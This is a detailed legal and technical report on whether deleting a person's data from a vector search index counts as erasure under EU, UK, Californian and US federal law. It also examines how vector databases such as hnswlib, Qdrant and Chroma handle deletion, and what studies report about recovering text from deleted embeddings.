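Czech companies also counted hashing as anonymisation, but the EDPB's blockchain guidelines treat even a hash made with a secret key as personal data. They add that once the controller deletes the key, it should no longer be possible to link the hash to the original, provided the key has not leaked and nobody has broken the algorithm. An unkeyed hash has no such protection against guessing.

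Someone can also guess the text behind a leftover vector from a public encoder, even with some noise added. Deleting Keller's text and metadata is therefore not enough to make the vector anonymous.

### Four outcomes and their legal standing

The GDPR does not define erasure. The table gives the most likely legal standing of four things an organisation might do with Keller's vectors. The confidence levels are estimates, because none of the national cases the EDPB describes decides whether anonymising data or destroying a key counts as erasure.

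| Outcome | Does it count as erasure? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from search | No | Very high |
| Physically deleted | Yes, for that copy | Very high |
| Anonymised | Probably, if the association itself can no longer identify her | Moderate |
| Encrypted, with the key destroyed | Probably, if no usable copy of the key or the data survives | Moderate to low |

### Hidden from search

Soft deletion leaves the data in storage, and storage is a form of processing under the GDPR. A caseworker may no longer find Keller's vectors, but an administrator or a thief still could.

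Hiding the data can be a useful interim step. The EDPB suggests restricting processing under Article 18 while a controller checks whether it must grant a request. The association could hide Keller's vectors on the day she writes and delete them once it has checked the exceptions. Until then, it could not tell her that it had erased them.

### Physically deleted

Physical deletion is the clearest way to comply. The EDPB points out that in *Nowak* the CJEU associated the erasure of exam scripts with their destruction. A controller that deletes one copy must still erase the others. Several German controllers had trouble proving that digital data could not be recovered, and the EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it.

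Another EDPB document, *Guidelines 5/2019*, is the wrong authority for the rule that erasure must be "verifiable and irreversible", though some technical papers cite it for that rule. It sets out criteria for the right to be forgotten in search engine cases, in which a person asks a search engine to stop showing certain results for their name. Delisting removes those results but leaves the linked pages online, so it is closer to hiding a record than to destroying it.

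The EDPB considers that its guidance on the grounds and exceptions in Article 17 may be relevant, to a certain extent, to other controllers. An organisation can cite the GDPR's accountability principle and the 2026 report as support for verifying its deletions, although the report's recommendations are not binding.

### Anonymised

The argument that proper anonymisation satisfies Article 17 is strong. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so once nobody can identify Keller, the association has no personal data left to erase. The blockchain guidelines repeatedly treat erasure and anonymisation as alternatives. For example, they say that a controller must delete or anonymise data when a retention period ends or when someone withdraws the consent on which storage depends.

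The opposing argument starts from Article 17, which refers to erasure and not to anonymisation. The EDPB states that its draft guidelines on anonymisation give no guidance on how to interpret legal provisions that may require erasure of the original data (paragraph 10). Anonymised data, unlike deleted data, can also become personal again as re-identification techniques improve. The enforcement report suggests anonymisation as a safeguard while a controller needs more time to erase the data, which implies that deletion will still follow.

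The EDPB adopted both sets of guidelines at the same meeting in July 2026, according to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The blockchain guidelines are final, while the anonymisation guidelines are still a draft. Paragraph 10 also leaves the question open without rejecting anonymisation. For these reasons, the blockchain guidelines carry more weight and the first argument is probably right.

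Anonymising the data counts as erasure only if they are anonymous for the association itself, not just for the analytics firm, and the association doesn't keep the original. Anonymisation is also processing that needs a legal basis, and the association has to document the method and its tests. For 14 separate vectors, deletion is less work.

Anonymisation makes more sense for totals and averages. If the association has counted 600 complaints about damp, it doesn't have to recount after deleting Keller's letters, because nobody can tell from the total that she complained.

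### When the system makes deletion difficult

The EDPB says that technical impossibility cannot justify a breach of the GDPR. It took this principle from a 2024 report on ChatGPT, so the principle is not confined to blockchains. A controller therefore can't justify a breach by saying that its database can't remove a single vector, or that doing so would damage the index, even though the German regulators found that some systems do lack tools for deleting specific data.

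Under the blockchain guidelines, complying with the GDPR may require deleting the whole chain if its designers made no provision for deletion. Where removing a single entry is impracticable, the controller should have designed the system so that the entry can be made anonymous on request. This means keeping directly identifying data off the chain, and erasing any data stored elsewhere that would identify the person indirectly.

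The association can't easily borrow that solution for its index. Deleting Keller's letters and metadata would remove the data stored elsewhere, but her vectors could still reveal something about her on their own. The association also needs the solution much less. A blockchain has copies on many computers whose owners must agree to a change, while the association controls its index and can build a new one from the remaining 9,986 chunks. The cost of rebuilding might justify a short delay, but not keeping the vectors.

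### Encrypted, with the key destroyed

Key destruction is attractive for backups because the association could make old copies unreadable without editing them. If it encrypted each tenant's data with a separate key, it could destroy Keller's key and leave the other tenants' data intact. With a single key for the whole backup, it could not make Keller's data unreadable without doing the same to every other tenant's.

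The EDPB's blockchain guidelines say that deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, at least until someone breaks the algorithm or decryption techniques advance far enough, and unless the key had already leaked. They also say that encrypted personal data are still personal data. Paragraph 91 of the EDPB's draft on anonymisation says that encryption differs from anonymisation because it is by nature meant to be reversible. A controller therefore has to ask whether anyone with access could decrypt the data by means reasonably likely to be used, even if they don't have the key now.

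Neither document says explicitly whether destroying the key counts as erasure. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the final guidelines for not explaining when encryption or hashing might anonymise data, particularly after *EDPS v SRB*.

The general test for anonymous data still supports key destruction in a well-designed system. The likelihood of identifying Keller from the encrypted file is insignificant today if the encryption is strong, no copy of the key survives, and nobody has the data in readable form. The argument is weaker than for ordinary anonymisation because the file still contains all the data, which someone could recover if the encryption failed.

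The blockchain guidelines warn that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually become obsolete if the data stay in place indefinitely. A controller using a blockchain may have no alternative to relying on encryption, but the association can delete a backup. It should therefore rely on destroying Keller's key only for the weeks until the backup expires, and then delete the encrypted file as well.

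## The same questions under UK and US law

In the UK, the results for the housing association would be nearly the same as in the EU. California's main privacy law generally applies only to for-profit businesses, so a commercial landlord holding the same 10,000 chunks is a fairer comparison there. The table shows how each law treats Keller's data before any exceptions apply.

| | EU | UK | California |
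|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's own vectors | Personal data | Personal data | Personal information |
| Analytics firm's copy | Probably personal data | Probably personal data | Probably personal information, but a small firm may have no duties |
| Chunks Keller can ask to see | 14 | 14, if a reasonable search finds them | 14, if collected since 2022 |
| Chunks she can ask to have deleted | 14 | 14 | 9, rising to 14 under a 2026 act |
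| Deleted data in backups | A short, fixed expiry is safest | May stay until overwritten if nobody uses them | May stay until someone restores the backup or uses it commercially |

No general US federal law gives people these rights. Federal rules matter mainly when a company has misled people about their data, or when the data are medical records.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK GDPR defines personal data in the same way as the EU GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change that definition. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, part of its 2025 guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation, remains the best guide to the UK test, although it is under review because of the Act.

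The ICO, like the CJEU in the later case *EDPS v SRB*, takes the view that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The CJEU's judgment does not bind UK courts. The ICO also gives a processor's copy the same status as the controller's. An organisation that keeps the original data holds pseudonymised data, not anonymous data. The association's vectors are therefore personal data while it has the letters, and so is the cloud host's copy.

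For the analytics firm's copy, the ICO requires a "motivated intruder" test. The association has to imagine a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. This intruder can use the internet, public records and AI chatbots, question the individual's acquaintances, and advertise for acquaintances to come forward.

Such an intruder could easily carry out candidate matching. Someone with the firm's file could fill in the association's standard letters with names from the electoral roll, or ask Keller's neighbours for copies of their complaints. Neither approach takes much expertise if the encoder is public.

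Embedding inversion takes more skill, and the ICO doesn't assume that every intruder is a specialist. But it expects organisations to consider more capable attackers when the data are financial or confidential, and its list of possible intruders includes researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation. Letters about rent arrears are sensitive enough that the association should also test whether its embeddings can be inverted.

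The intruder also has to be reasonably certain of the result. Under ICO guidance, an educated guess about someone's identity is not a disclosure of personal data, even if it is correct. A perfect match with an instalment letter that names Keller is much more than a guess, but a prediction from a classifier that is right about a third of the time usually isn't.

The vectors are probably personal data for the firm, as in the EU. If the firm received them as anonymous and then found that it could identify a tenant, it would have to treat them as personal data and tell the association.

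### UK searches and data "beyond use"

The 2025 Act wrote into statute that a person making an access request is entitled only to what the controller can find through a reasonable and proportionate search. The EDPB recognises no such general limit.

The difference would be small for Keller, because searching by sender, name and meaning takes little time in a store built for it. But the association would not have to read all 10,000 chunks. If it missed the 14th chunk because nobody thought to search for parking complaints, it would have a better defence than in the EU.

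Under the ICO's *Right to erasure* guidance, a controller has to take steps to erase data from backups as well as live systems. If it can't overwrite a backup immediately, it has to put the data "beyond use" and tell the person clearly what will happen to their data.

The ICO set out conditions for this in 2012, under an earlier law. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012), the organisation had to have no intention of using the data, give no other organisation access to them, protect them properly and commit to deleting them permanently once that became technically feasible. In return, the ICO suspended people's right of access to the data. This concession may not have survived under the current law, so the association would be safer not relying on it.

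The association also can't safely treat a soft-deleted vector in its live index as beyond use. The current guidance concerns backups that can't be overwritten immediately, whereas the association can rebuild its index. Separate ICO guidance accepts putting data beyond use more generally where deletion is "not technically possible", but it covers only law enforcement processing.

### Whether California's definition covers an index

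The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects residents of the state. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), a for-profit company falls under it if it meets one of three thresholds:

- annual revenue above $25 million, a figure that the state adjusts periodically
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year
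- earning at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information

A landlord with 2,000 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month takes in $36 million a year, which is enough for the CCPA to apply. The analytics firm may be too small to be covered, in which case it would have no CCPA duties to Keller even if it could identify her.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, personal information is anything that identifies, relates to or describes a particular person or household, or that could reasonably be linked with one. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, added that it can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

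An earlier draft named the weights of neural networks instead of AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) reports that the bill's author agreed to the change after industry groups objected, but maintained that personal information remains personal however a business stores it. She compared language models to .zip files, and argued that a business that used one to compress personal information and send it to a buyer should have the same duties as if it had sent a compressed spreadsheet.

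After the change, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still asked for a veto, arguing that weights are "just numbers" and contain no personal information. It also complained that the bill did not define "AI systems".

The landlord's chatbot fits the final wording because it can output Keller's letters. A file of vectors fits less clearly, because it outputs nothing until someone runs a search or an inversion tool on it. But the statute's list is not exhaustive, so the file doesn't have to match one of the examples. A .zip file is a good comparison for the vector of a short email, which Vec2Text can restore word for word, but a poor one for the vector of a full page.

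Under AB 1008, vectors can therefore be personal information even though they are numbers, but only if someone can link them to a person. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo for the state's privacy regulator, described the bill as underscoring existing law, which supports reading the bill as a rule about formats.

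The CCPA excludes deidentified information, which nobody can reasonably link to a particular person or use to infer something about them. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. The contract is compulsory, unlike under the EDPB's draft, but a file still doesn't qualify if someone could reasonably recover tenants' names from it. Despite its public commitment, the landlord may attack its own vectors to test whether deidentification has worked, because the statute allows such tests.

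### What Keller can ask for in California

The right of access covers personal information a business has collected *about* a person, so it includes the five chunks from neighbours' letters. Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) require the landlord to acknowledge Keller's request within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or 90 if it explains the delay. The answer covers the previous 12 months by default. She can ask for older information if the landlord collected it on or after 1 January 2022, unless providing it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

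A business doesn't have to search records that are hard to access if it keeps them solely for legal or compliance purposes and neither sells them nor uses them commercially. To rely on this exception, it must tell the person which kinds of record it didn't search. A vector index in daily use would not qualify, though a restricted archive might.

The regulations also forbid disclosing some data even to the person concerned, such as bank account numbers, passwords and unique biometric data. If Keller's instalment letter quoted her account number, the landlord would have to black it out, whereas a copy provided under EU law would normally include it. The landlord should also withhold the vector for the chunk containing the number, as with the neighbours' redacted letters.

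The ban on disclosing biometric data would cover a faceprint, which may itself be an embedding. The business must still tell the person specifically what kind of biometric data it holds and let them confirm that the data match theirs. The regulations do not specify whether ordinary text embeddings belong in the copy.

California is clearer on inferences. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the state attorney general concluded that the right of access covers inferences a business generates internally (Bonta and Lee, 2022). WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) sets out two conditions: the inference comes from personal information, and the business uses it to create a profile of the person. A "frequent complainer" label meets both. Keller's vectors come from personal information, but they probably don't meet the second condition because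 the landlord uses them to find letters. They can still be personal information because they are linked to her.

The right to deletion is narrower than the right of access. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, people can ask a business to delete only the information it collected *from* them. Keller can therefore ask the landlord to delete the nine chunks from her own letters, but not the five from her neighbours.

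If the landlord argued that it computed her nine vectors itself and did not collect them from her, the argument would be weak, because the information she supplied would survive in another format, and the format doesn't matter under AB 1008. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* expressly requires data brokers to delete inferences, but the general deletion rule has no such wording.

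California's new act, SB 923, will extend deletion to information collected *about* a person, including the neighbours' chunks. The governor approved it on 27 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026). California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date.

CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) presents the act as closing a loophole and matching the law in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey. The act also lets businesses keep a suppression list, which holds the minimum data needed to ensure that deleted information stays deleted. The landlord could keep Keller's name and tenancy number on that list, but would hardly need her old vectors.

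Even under SB 923, a Californian landlord has broader grounds to refuse a request than one in the EU. The bill text reproduced by CalMatters (2026) keeps an exception for purely internal uses that fit the person's expectations and the context in which they supplied the information. While Keller is a tenant, the landlord could argue that searching her old repair requests is such a use, but that argument becomes much weaker once she moves out.

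### How a Californian business deletes

The regulations let a business comply by permanently and completely erasing the information, deidentifying it, or aggregating it. California thus expressly accepts an alternative to erasure, while EU law has not settled whether one is acceptable. If the landlord deleted Keller's text and metadata but kept her vectors, it would have to meet every condition for deidentification.

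The California Privacy Protection Agency lets businesses postpone deletion from an archive or backup until someone restores it to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. There is no fixed time limit, so a landlord could keep Keller's vectors in an untouched backup for years, which would be very hard to defend in the EU.

Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, cite a legislative analysis suggesting that businesses could comply with deletion requests by blocking personal information in an AI system's inputs and outputs. They point out that this would not necessarily be enough if the law treats the model itself as containing personal information. Relying on a filter is even harder to justify for a vector index, because the landlord can remove Keller's entries, and a filter on the chatbot would leave them in storage.

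A separate scheme covers data brokers, which are broadly businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. The analytics firm might become one if it sold the vectors. Brokers must download the state's list of deletion requests at least every 45 days. The list contains hashed identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The broker hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches.

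This procedure would miss Keller's vectors. The firm's file has no email addresses or phone numbers to hash, so the firm would report "record not found", even if an inversion attack could recover her name.

### Federal deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, doesn't accept hashing as anonymisation. In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), FTC staff warned that companies can still use hashes to identify or track people.

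The same reasoning applies to vectors of standard letters, but the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices rather than a general definition of personal data. The clearest risk is for a company that promises customers it shares only anonymous data and then shares vectors that someone can trace to those customers.

The FTC has also ordered a company to delete embeddings. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data unlawfully collected from children and any algorithms derived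 from that data.

The Everalbum order is useful because it lists embeddings separately from both the source photos and the trained models. But it binds only Everalbum and gives Keller no right to demand deletion herself. It also concerns face embeddings, which, unlike vectors of letters, are used to recognise people.

### Embedded clinical notes

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information held by most healthcare providers, by insurers and by companies that work for them. It would cover a hospital that embedded its clinical notes, but not the landlord, even if Keller's letters described her son's asthma.

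HIPAA's privacy rule allows two methods of de-identification. The first, expert determination, requires a qualified expert to find and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information reasonably available to that recipient. This resembles the EU's standard, and the expert could use the same inversion and matching tests.

The second route, called safe harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient.

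Because Vec2Text can recover names from the embeddings of short clinical notes, a hospital that relies on HIPAA's safe harbor should strip the identifiers before it embeds the text.

Cleaned notes could meet the safe harbor standard and still be personal data in the EU if unusual details identify a patient without any of the listed identifiers. Under US health department guidance, merely knowing about re-identification research does not count as actual knowledge, so published inversion attacks alone would not rule out safe harbor.

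HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records and to request corrections, but no general right to erasure. If the same information is in several places, a hospital has to provide it only once. That supports giving the patient the text of a note without its vector.

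## What a delete command does inside a vector index

When the housing association tells its database to delete Keller's 14 vectors, the database usually confirms within milliseconds, but this means only that searches will no longer return them. Because of the structure that makes searches fast, many products keep the numbers in the index file until a later event removes them. In a store with little activity, that event may never happen.

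### How a graph index finds a chunk

Many vector databases use HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a design that Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016). HNSW links each vector to some of its closest neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the query.

Suppose a store has six chunks that lie along a line, so one number gives each chunk's position. The bottom layer contains all six. The top layer contains a random selection, here two chunks joined by one long link.

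| Chunk | Position | Links in the bottom layer | Also in the top layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0 | Bins | Yes |
| Bins | 2 | Parking, heating | No |
| Heating | 5 | Bins, mould | Yes |
| Mould (Keller's) | 8 | Heating, flooded cellar | No |
| Flooded cellar | 10 | Mould, asthma | No |
| Asthma | 11 | Flooded cellar | No |

A caseworker asks about damp, and the question lands at position 10.4.

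1. The search starts in the top layer at "parking", 10.4 away from the question. It moves to "heating", which is 5.4 away.
2. The top layer has nothing closer, so the search drops to the bottom layer and continues from "heating".
3. It compares the question with the neighbours of "heating" and moves to "mould", 2.4 away.
4. From there it moves to "flooded cellar", 0.4 away. The remaining neighbour, "asthma", is 0.6 away, so the search stops.

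A real index has more layers and often 16 or more links per vector. The search also keeps several good candidates instead of one, so it can return the *k* closest chunks.

If the software simply removed Keller's chunk and its two links, no path would lead from "heating" to "flooded cellar". The last two chunks would still be in the file, but a search that starts at "parking" could not find them.

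This also happens in real indexes, where some links run in only one direction. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, call a vector unreachable if it has outgoing links but no incoming ones. They repeatedly deleted 5% of a test collection and reinserted the same vectors, using the standard update procedure of hnswlib, a widely used HNSW library. After about 3,000 rounds, between 3% and 4% of the vectors were unreachable, and a more thorough search setting did not find them.

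### Hiding the vector

Soft deletion avoids the problem by leaving the vector and its links in place. In the example, the search still passes through "mould" on its way to "flooded cellar", and the software drops "mould" from the results.

According to the hnswlib 0.8.0 manual (copy held by Ecosyste.ms), the `mark_deleted` command omits a vector from search results. The `unmark_deleted` command brings the vector back, so `mark_deleted` can't have erased it. A third command, `get_items`, returns the stored numbers for any identifier.

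Speed is another reason to postpone removal. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) cites tests in which immediate deletion slowed two ordinary databases, Redis and PostgreSQL, by up to 20%. The paper finds that many computer systems delete lazily or only at the surface, so vector databases are not unusual.

Searches also continue to use hidden vectors. In *Beyond Output Filtering*, Culatana and Li (2026) tested version 1.11.0 of Faiss, a vector search library from Meta, with 114,516 vectors, 70% of which they treated as deleted. Faiss made 1,535,152 distance calculations both with and without its filter for excluding deleted vectors. When Culatana and Li replayed 100 of the queries step by step, every one involved a comparison with at least one deleted vector, although none appeared in the results. They found the same order of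 steps in hnswlib's code.

Culatana and Li point out that an outsider who sees only search results can't exploit this. The 70% is also far from Keller's case, where 14 of 10,000 vectors are marked. Mainly searches near the subjects of her letters would touch those vectors, but each of those searches would still use data that the association had told her it no longer held.

### Getting the numbers out

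Software can remove a hidden vector in several ways.

With slot reuse, a new vector takes the old one's place in the file. *Curator* (2024) describes how this overwrites the old numbers and updates the links around them. If only Keller's 14 vectors are marked, 14 new chunks will overwrite them all, but her vectors stay if no new letters arrive. In hnswlib, slot reuse is off by default, and the operator has to enable it when creating or loading the index and again when adding vectors.

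Graph repair removes the vector and reconnects its neighbours. In the example, the software would link "heating" directly to "flooded cellar". *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) considers a version that links all the removed vector's neighbours to one another. Sixteen neighbours would need up to 120 links, and an index that limits the links per vector may not have room for them all. Practical systems therefore use rules of thumb to choose which links to add.

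Segment compaction suits databases that divide their vectors into segments, each with its own index. The database copies a segment's live vectors into a new segment and discards the old one. A full rebuild does the same for the whole store.

| Method | Keller's numbers | Links around them | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Stay | Stay | At once |
| Slot reuse | A new vector overwrites them | Software repairs them | When a new vector arrives |
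| Graph repair | Leave the index, though the file may keep them until something reuses the space | Software reconnects the neighbours | At once or in batches |
| Segment compaction | Absent from the new segment | Software builds them afresh | At a set threshold or on command |
| Full rebuild | Absent from the new index | Software builds them afresh | On command |

After compaction or a rebuild, the old file still has to be deleted. Ordinary file deletion frees the space without overwriting it, so the vectors in that file can remain on the disk for a while.

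Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, measured how three of the options affect search. They kept 500,000 vectors in an HNSW index and replaced 100,000 at a time. Marking vectors as deleted was fastest, but accuracy kept falling with each round. When they removed vectors and their links without repairing the graph, accuracy levelled off, with the true closest vector among the first ten results for about 82% of queries. Rebuilding restored the original accuracy but took the most computation. An operator who marks vectors therefore has a reason to rebuild eventually, whatever the law requires. With 14 deletions in 10,000, though, the loss of accuracy would be too small to notice.

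### Flat, clustered and disk-based indexes

A flat index is a list of vectors, and a search compares the query with all of them. No search path depends on Keller's vectors, so the software can remove them without making any others unreachable. This design is fast enough for 10,000 chunks, and an organisation that expects many erasure requests has a good reason to prefer it.

A clustered (IVF) index groups vectors around centres and searches only the groups whose centres are closest to the query. *The Faiss library* (2024) explains that Faiss can remove vectors from such an index by identifier, although it may have to scan the groups to find them. Faiss's HNSW index does not support removal. The reference page for the removal command, Docs.rs' *faiss_Index_remove_ids*, states only that the command is "Not supported by all indexes". Whether an operator can delete a vector may therefore depend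 on a setting that someone chose for speed.

Disk-based graph indexes are designed for stores too large for memory. According to Xiao and colleagues and Yamashita and colleagues, one of these indexes, FreshDiskANN, keeps a list of deleted vectors and processes it in batches, reconnecting their neighbours in the graph. The deleted vectors stay on the disk until the next batch.

### Traces in centres and codebooks

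Removing a vector from a clustered index doesn't change the centre of its group. *The Faiss library* notes that such indexes are fitted to the data and need explicit updates if the data change significantly. A centre is usually the average of the *n* vectors in its group when the software computed it:

**c** = (**x**₁ + **x**₂ + … + **x**ₙ) / n

Suppose the association's 10,000 vectors form 100 groups of 100, and one of Keller's vectors, **x**, is in one of them. If **c′** is the average of the other 99, then

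**c** − **c′** = (**x** − **c′**) / 100.

Her vector has shifted the centre by one hundredth of its distance from the others' average. The centre alone reveals little about her, but someone who copies the store after the deletion also has the other 99 vectors, and can recover **x** almost exactly by subtracting their contribution from the centre, as with the small averages discussed earlier.

The subtraction works only if the software computed the centre from exactly those 100 vectors and only one of them is missing. If two of Keller's vectors were in the group, the thief would get only their sum. New letters don't alter an old centre, but the thief would have to know which vectors arrived later and leave them out. The method follows from arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it as an attack. The risk is remote in practice for a centre that averages 100 letters. It is real for very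 small groups, because the centre of a group with one member is a copy of that member.

Compression codebooks carry fainter traces. Product quantisation might cut a vector of 768 numbers into 96 pieces of eight and replace each piece with the number of the most similar of 256 standard pieces. The codebook holds those standard pieces, each of which would average about 39 original pieces in an index built from 10,000 vectors. A thief could try the same subtraction piece by piece, but would need the other vectors at full precision, which a compressed index often doesn't keep. If the software fitted the centres or the codebook to public text, they contain no trace of Keller.

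### What common products do

The strongest evidence about products comes from their own documentation and from tests that read their files. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined the stored data of Chroma, Faiss and Weaviate. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same college, tested five systems from the outside, including Milvus and Pinecone. In its 270 trials, no system returned a deleted identifier. This confirms that the delete commands hide records properly, but it can't show what remains in storage.

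| Software | Effect of a delete command | When the numbers go, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Faiss 1.11.0, HNSW index | None available; the operator has to filter results | When the operator rebuilds the index |
| hnswlib 0.8.0 | Marks the vector | Never, unless the operator enables slot reuse or rebuilds |
| Chroma, version not stated | Hides the record; index file unchanged | No removal observed |
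| Weaviate 1.26.6 | Hides the record; storage grows slightly | Not established |
| Qdrant 1.17 | Marks the record | When a segment of at least 1,000 records is more than 20% deleted, or at any other rebuild of that segment |
| Milvus 2.3 | Hides the record | Not established |
| Pinecone | Hides the record | Not established |
| pgvector on PostgreSQL 18 | Marks the table row | At the next clean-up, which needs at least 50 changed rows to start automatically |

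Qdrant's *Optimizer* is the most explicit about timing. Keller's 14 vectors are 0.14% of the association's store. If all 10,000 vectors were in one segment, more than 2,000 would have to be marked as deleted before the deletions alone triggered a cleanup. Her vectors could remain there for years. Qdrant would remove them sooner if it rebuilt the segment for another reason, such as merging small segments or applying a changed index setting, because every rebuild drops deleted records. An operator can also lower the threshold.

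Other databases that use segments behave similarly. According to the forum thread *Removing items from k-NN index*, the search engine OpenSearch keeps deleted documents in the graph until it merges segments, and an operator can force a merge to remove them.

pgvector adds vector search to PostgreSQL, which keeps a deleted row until a clean-up called vacuuming. The PostgreSQL documentation gives a default of one minute between automatic checks, which sounds prompt. But 14 deleted rows are below the minimum of 50, and PostgreSQL raises that minimum further for large tables. The association could run the clean-up by hand.

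Pinecone's article *Aligning GenAI use cases and User privacy concerns* tells customers that after a deletion the retrieval system has no further knowledge of the user, because later queries return nothing about them. It does not say when Pinecone removes the vectors from its storage. Customers of a hosted service can't inspect the files, so the association would have to get that information from the provider in writing.

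### Reading deleted vectors from the file

Chakraborttii and colleagues set out to show that someone who can read the database's storage files directly, such as a database administrator or a thief with a backup, could recover deleted data.

The experiment embedded 5,000 Wikipedia passages with the open encoder GTR-base, loaded them into each of the three systems, and then deleted 500. Chroma returned nothing for the deleted identifiers, but its directory was the same size as before. hnswlib's `get_items` could still read all 500 vectors from the index file, and they were practically identical to the originals.

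The evidence for the other two systems is weaker. The Faiss index the researchers used has no delete function, so the 500 "deleted" vectors were never removed. That is a problem for anyone using this index, but it is not evidence that a deletion failed. In Weaviate, the researchers could not read the vectors because of its storage format. They inferred that the vectors remained because the data grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion, but new log entries would also make the data grow, whether or not the vectors were removed.

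The Chroma result is convincing for the version tested, but the paper doesn't identify that version. The paper also reports no test in which new records were added after the deletion, so it doesn't establish how long deleted vectors remain in a busy store.

### How much text came back

The researchers then ran a published Vec2Text model on the recovered vectors. They scored its output with ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences shared with the original text on a scale from 0 to 1.

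| Source of the vectors | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 500 | 0.207 | |
| Biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places |
| Synthetic clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | 0.005–0.009 | |
| OpenAI embeddings | Not stated | 0.020 | |

The overlap scores seem inflated by common words that match by chance, as in the Zero2Text tests with noise. In a separate test, the researchers added so much noise to the Wikipedia vectors that no similarity to the originals remained, and the output still scored about 0.073. Vectors under a secret rotation, which the model can't read, also scored 0.073. Chance matches are a better explanation than the researchers' conclusion that noise suppresses recovery without eliminating it. If chance matches account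 for 0.073 of the 0.207 score, about 0.134 came from the deleted vectors.

The same correction lowers their results on compression. They report that one-byte rounding preserves 93% of the reconstruction quality, product quantisation 78% and one-bit rounding 59%. Subtracting 0.073 from every score reduces these shares to about 90%, 66% and 37%.

The figures for names are better evidence, because a fluent sentence rarely contains the right surname by accident. Of the outputs generated from 200 vectors of pure noise, 42% included a person's name, but none matched a surname in the dataset. The researchers recovered a correct detail from nine of the 50 most distinctive deleted Wikipedia passages, whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They also recovered half the surnames from the synthetic clinical records, even though the ROUGE-L was only 0.085.

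But those records were computer-generated and fairly uniform, and the paper treats the result as an approximate upper bound for structured clinical text. Real intensive-care notes, full of doctors' shorthand, produced almost nothing. The researchers then trained the model further on 43,324 pairs of medical texts and vectors, including some from the same collection of notes, and used a wider search. These changes raised the score to 0.232, but only on the records they set aside for testing, of which there may have been about 20. The paper reports no names recovered from real notes.

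The OpenAI result also contradicts the paper's claim that an attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the victim used, because a model trained for GTR-base failed on OpenAI's vectors. The researchers had based the claim on 50 reconstructions from GTR-base vectors, using three other encoders to measure how similar they were to the originals. This tests the quality of the reconstructions without attacking another encoder's vectors. OpenAI's customers are still at risk, since others have trained inversion models for its encoders with much better results.

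Deleted data may be easier to recover from stored metadata than by inverting embeddings. Chroma keeps its metadata in SQLite, a small database that stores everything in one file. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite's ordinary delete command leaves the old content in the file until something overwrites it. They are concerned about encryption keys, but the same weakness could leave a deleted chunk's text or sender field readable without Vec2Text.

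### Encrypting the vector on deletion

The paper proposes a remedy called "epoch key rotation". When someone asks for erasure, the software encrypts that person's vectors in the index, discards the key and produces a signed record of the event. Vec2Text then recovered nothing. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds.

The method resembles key destruction for backups, but the software encrypts the vectors only at the moment of deletion, so earlier backups still contain them in readable form. In the live index, the effect is the same as overwriting the vectors with random numbers, which is useful and fast but doesn't require a key. The scrambled vectors remain in the graph. In the tests, searches found about 90% of the results they should have, so the researchers recommend removing the scrambled vectors later and repairing the links.

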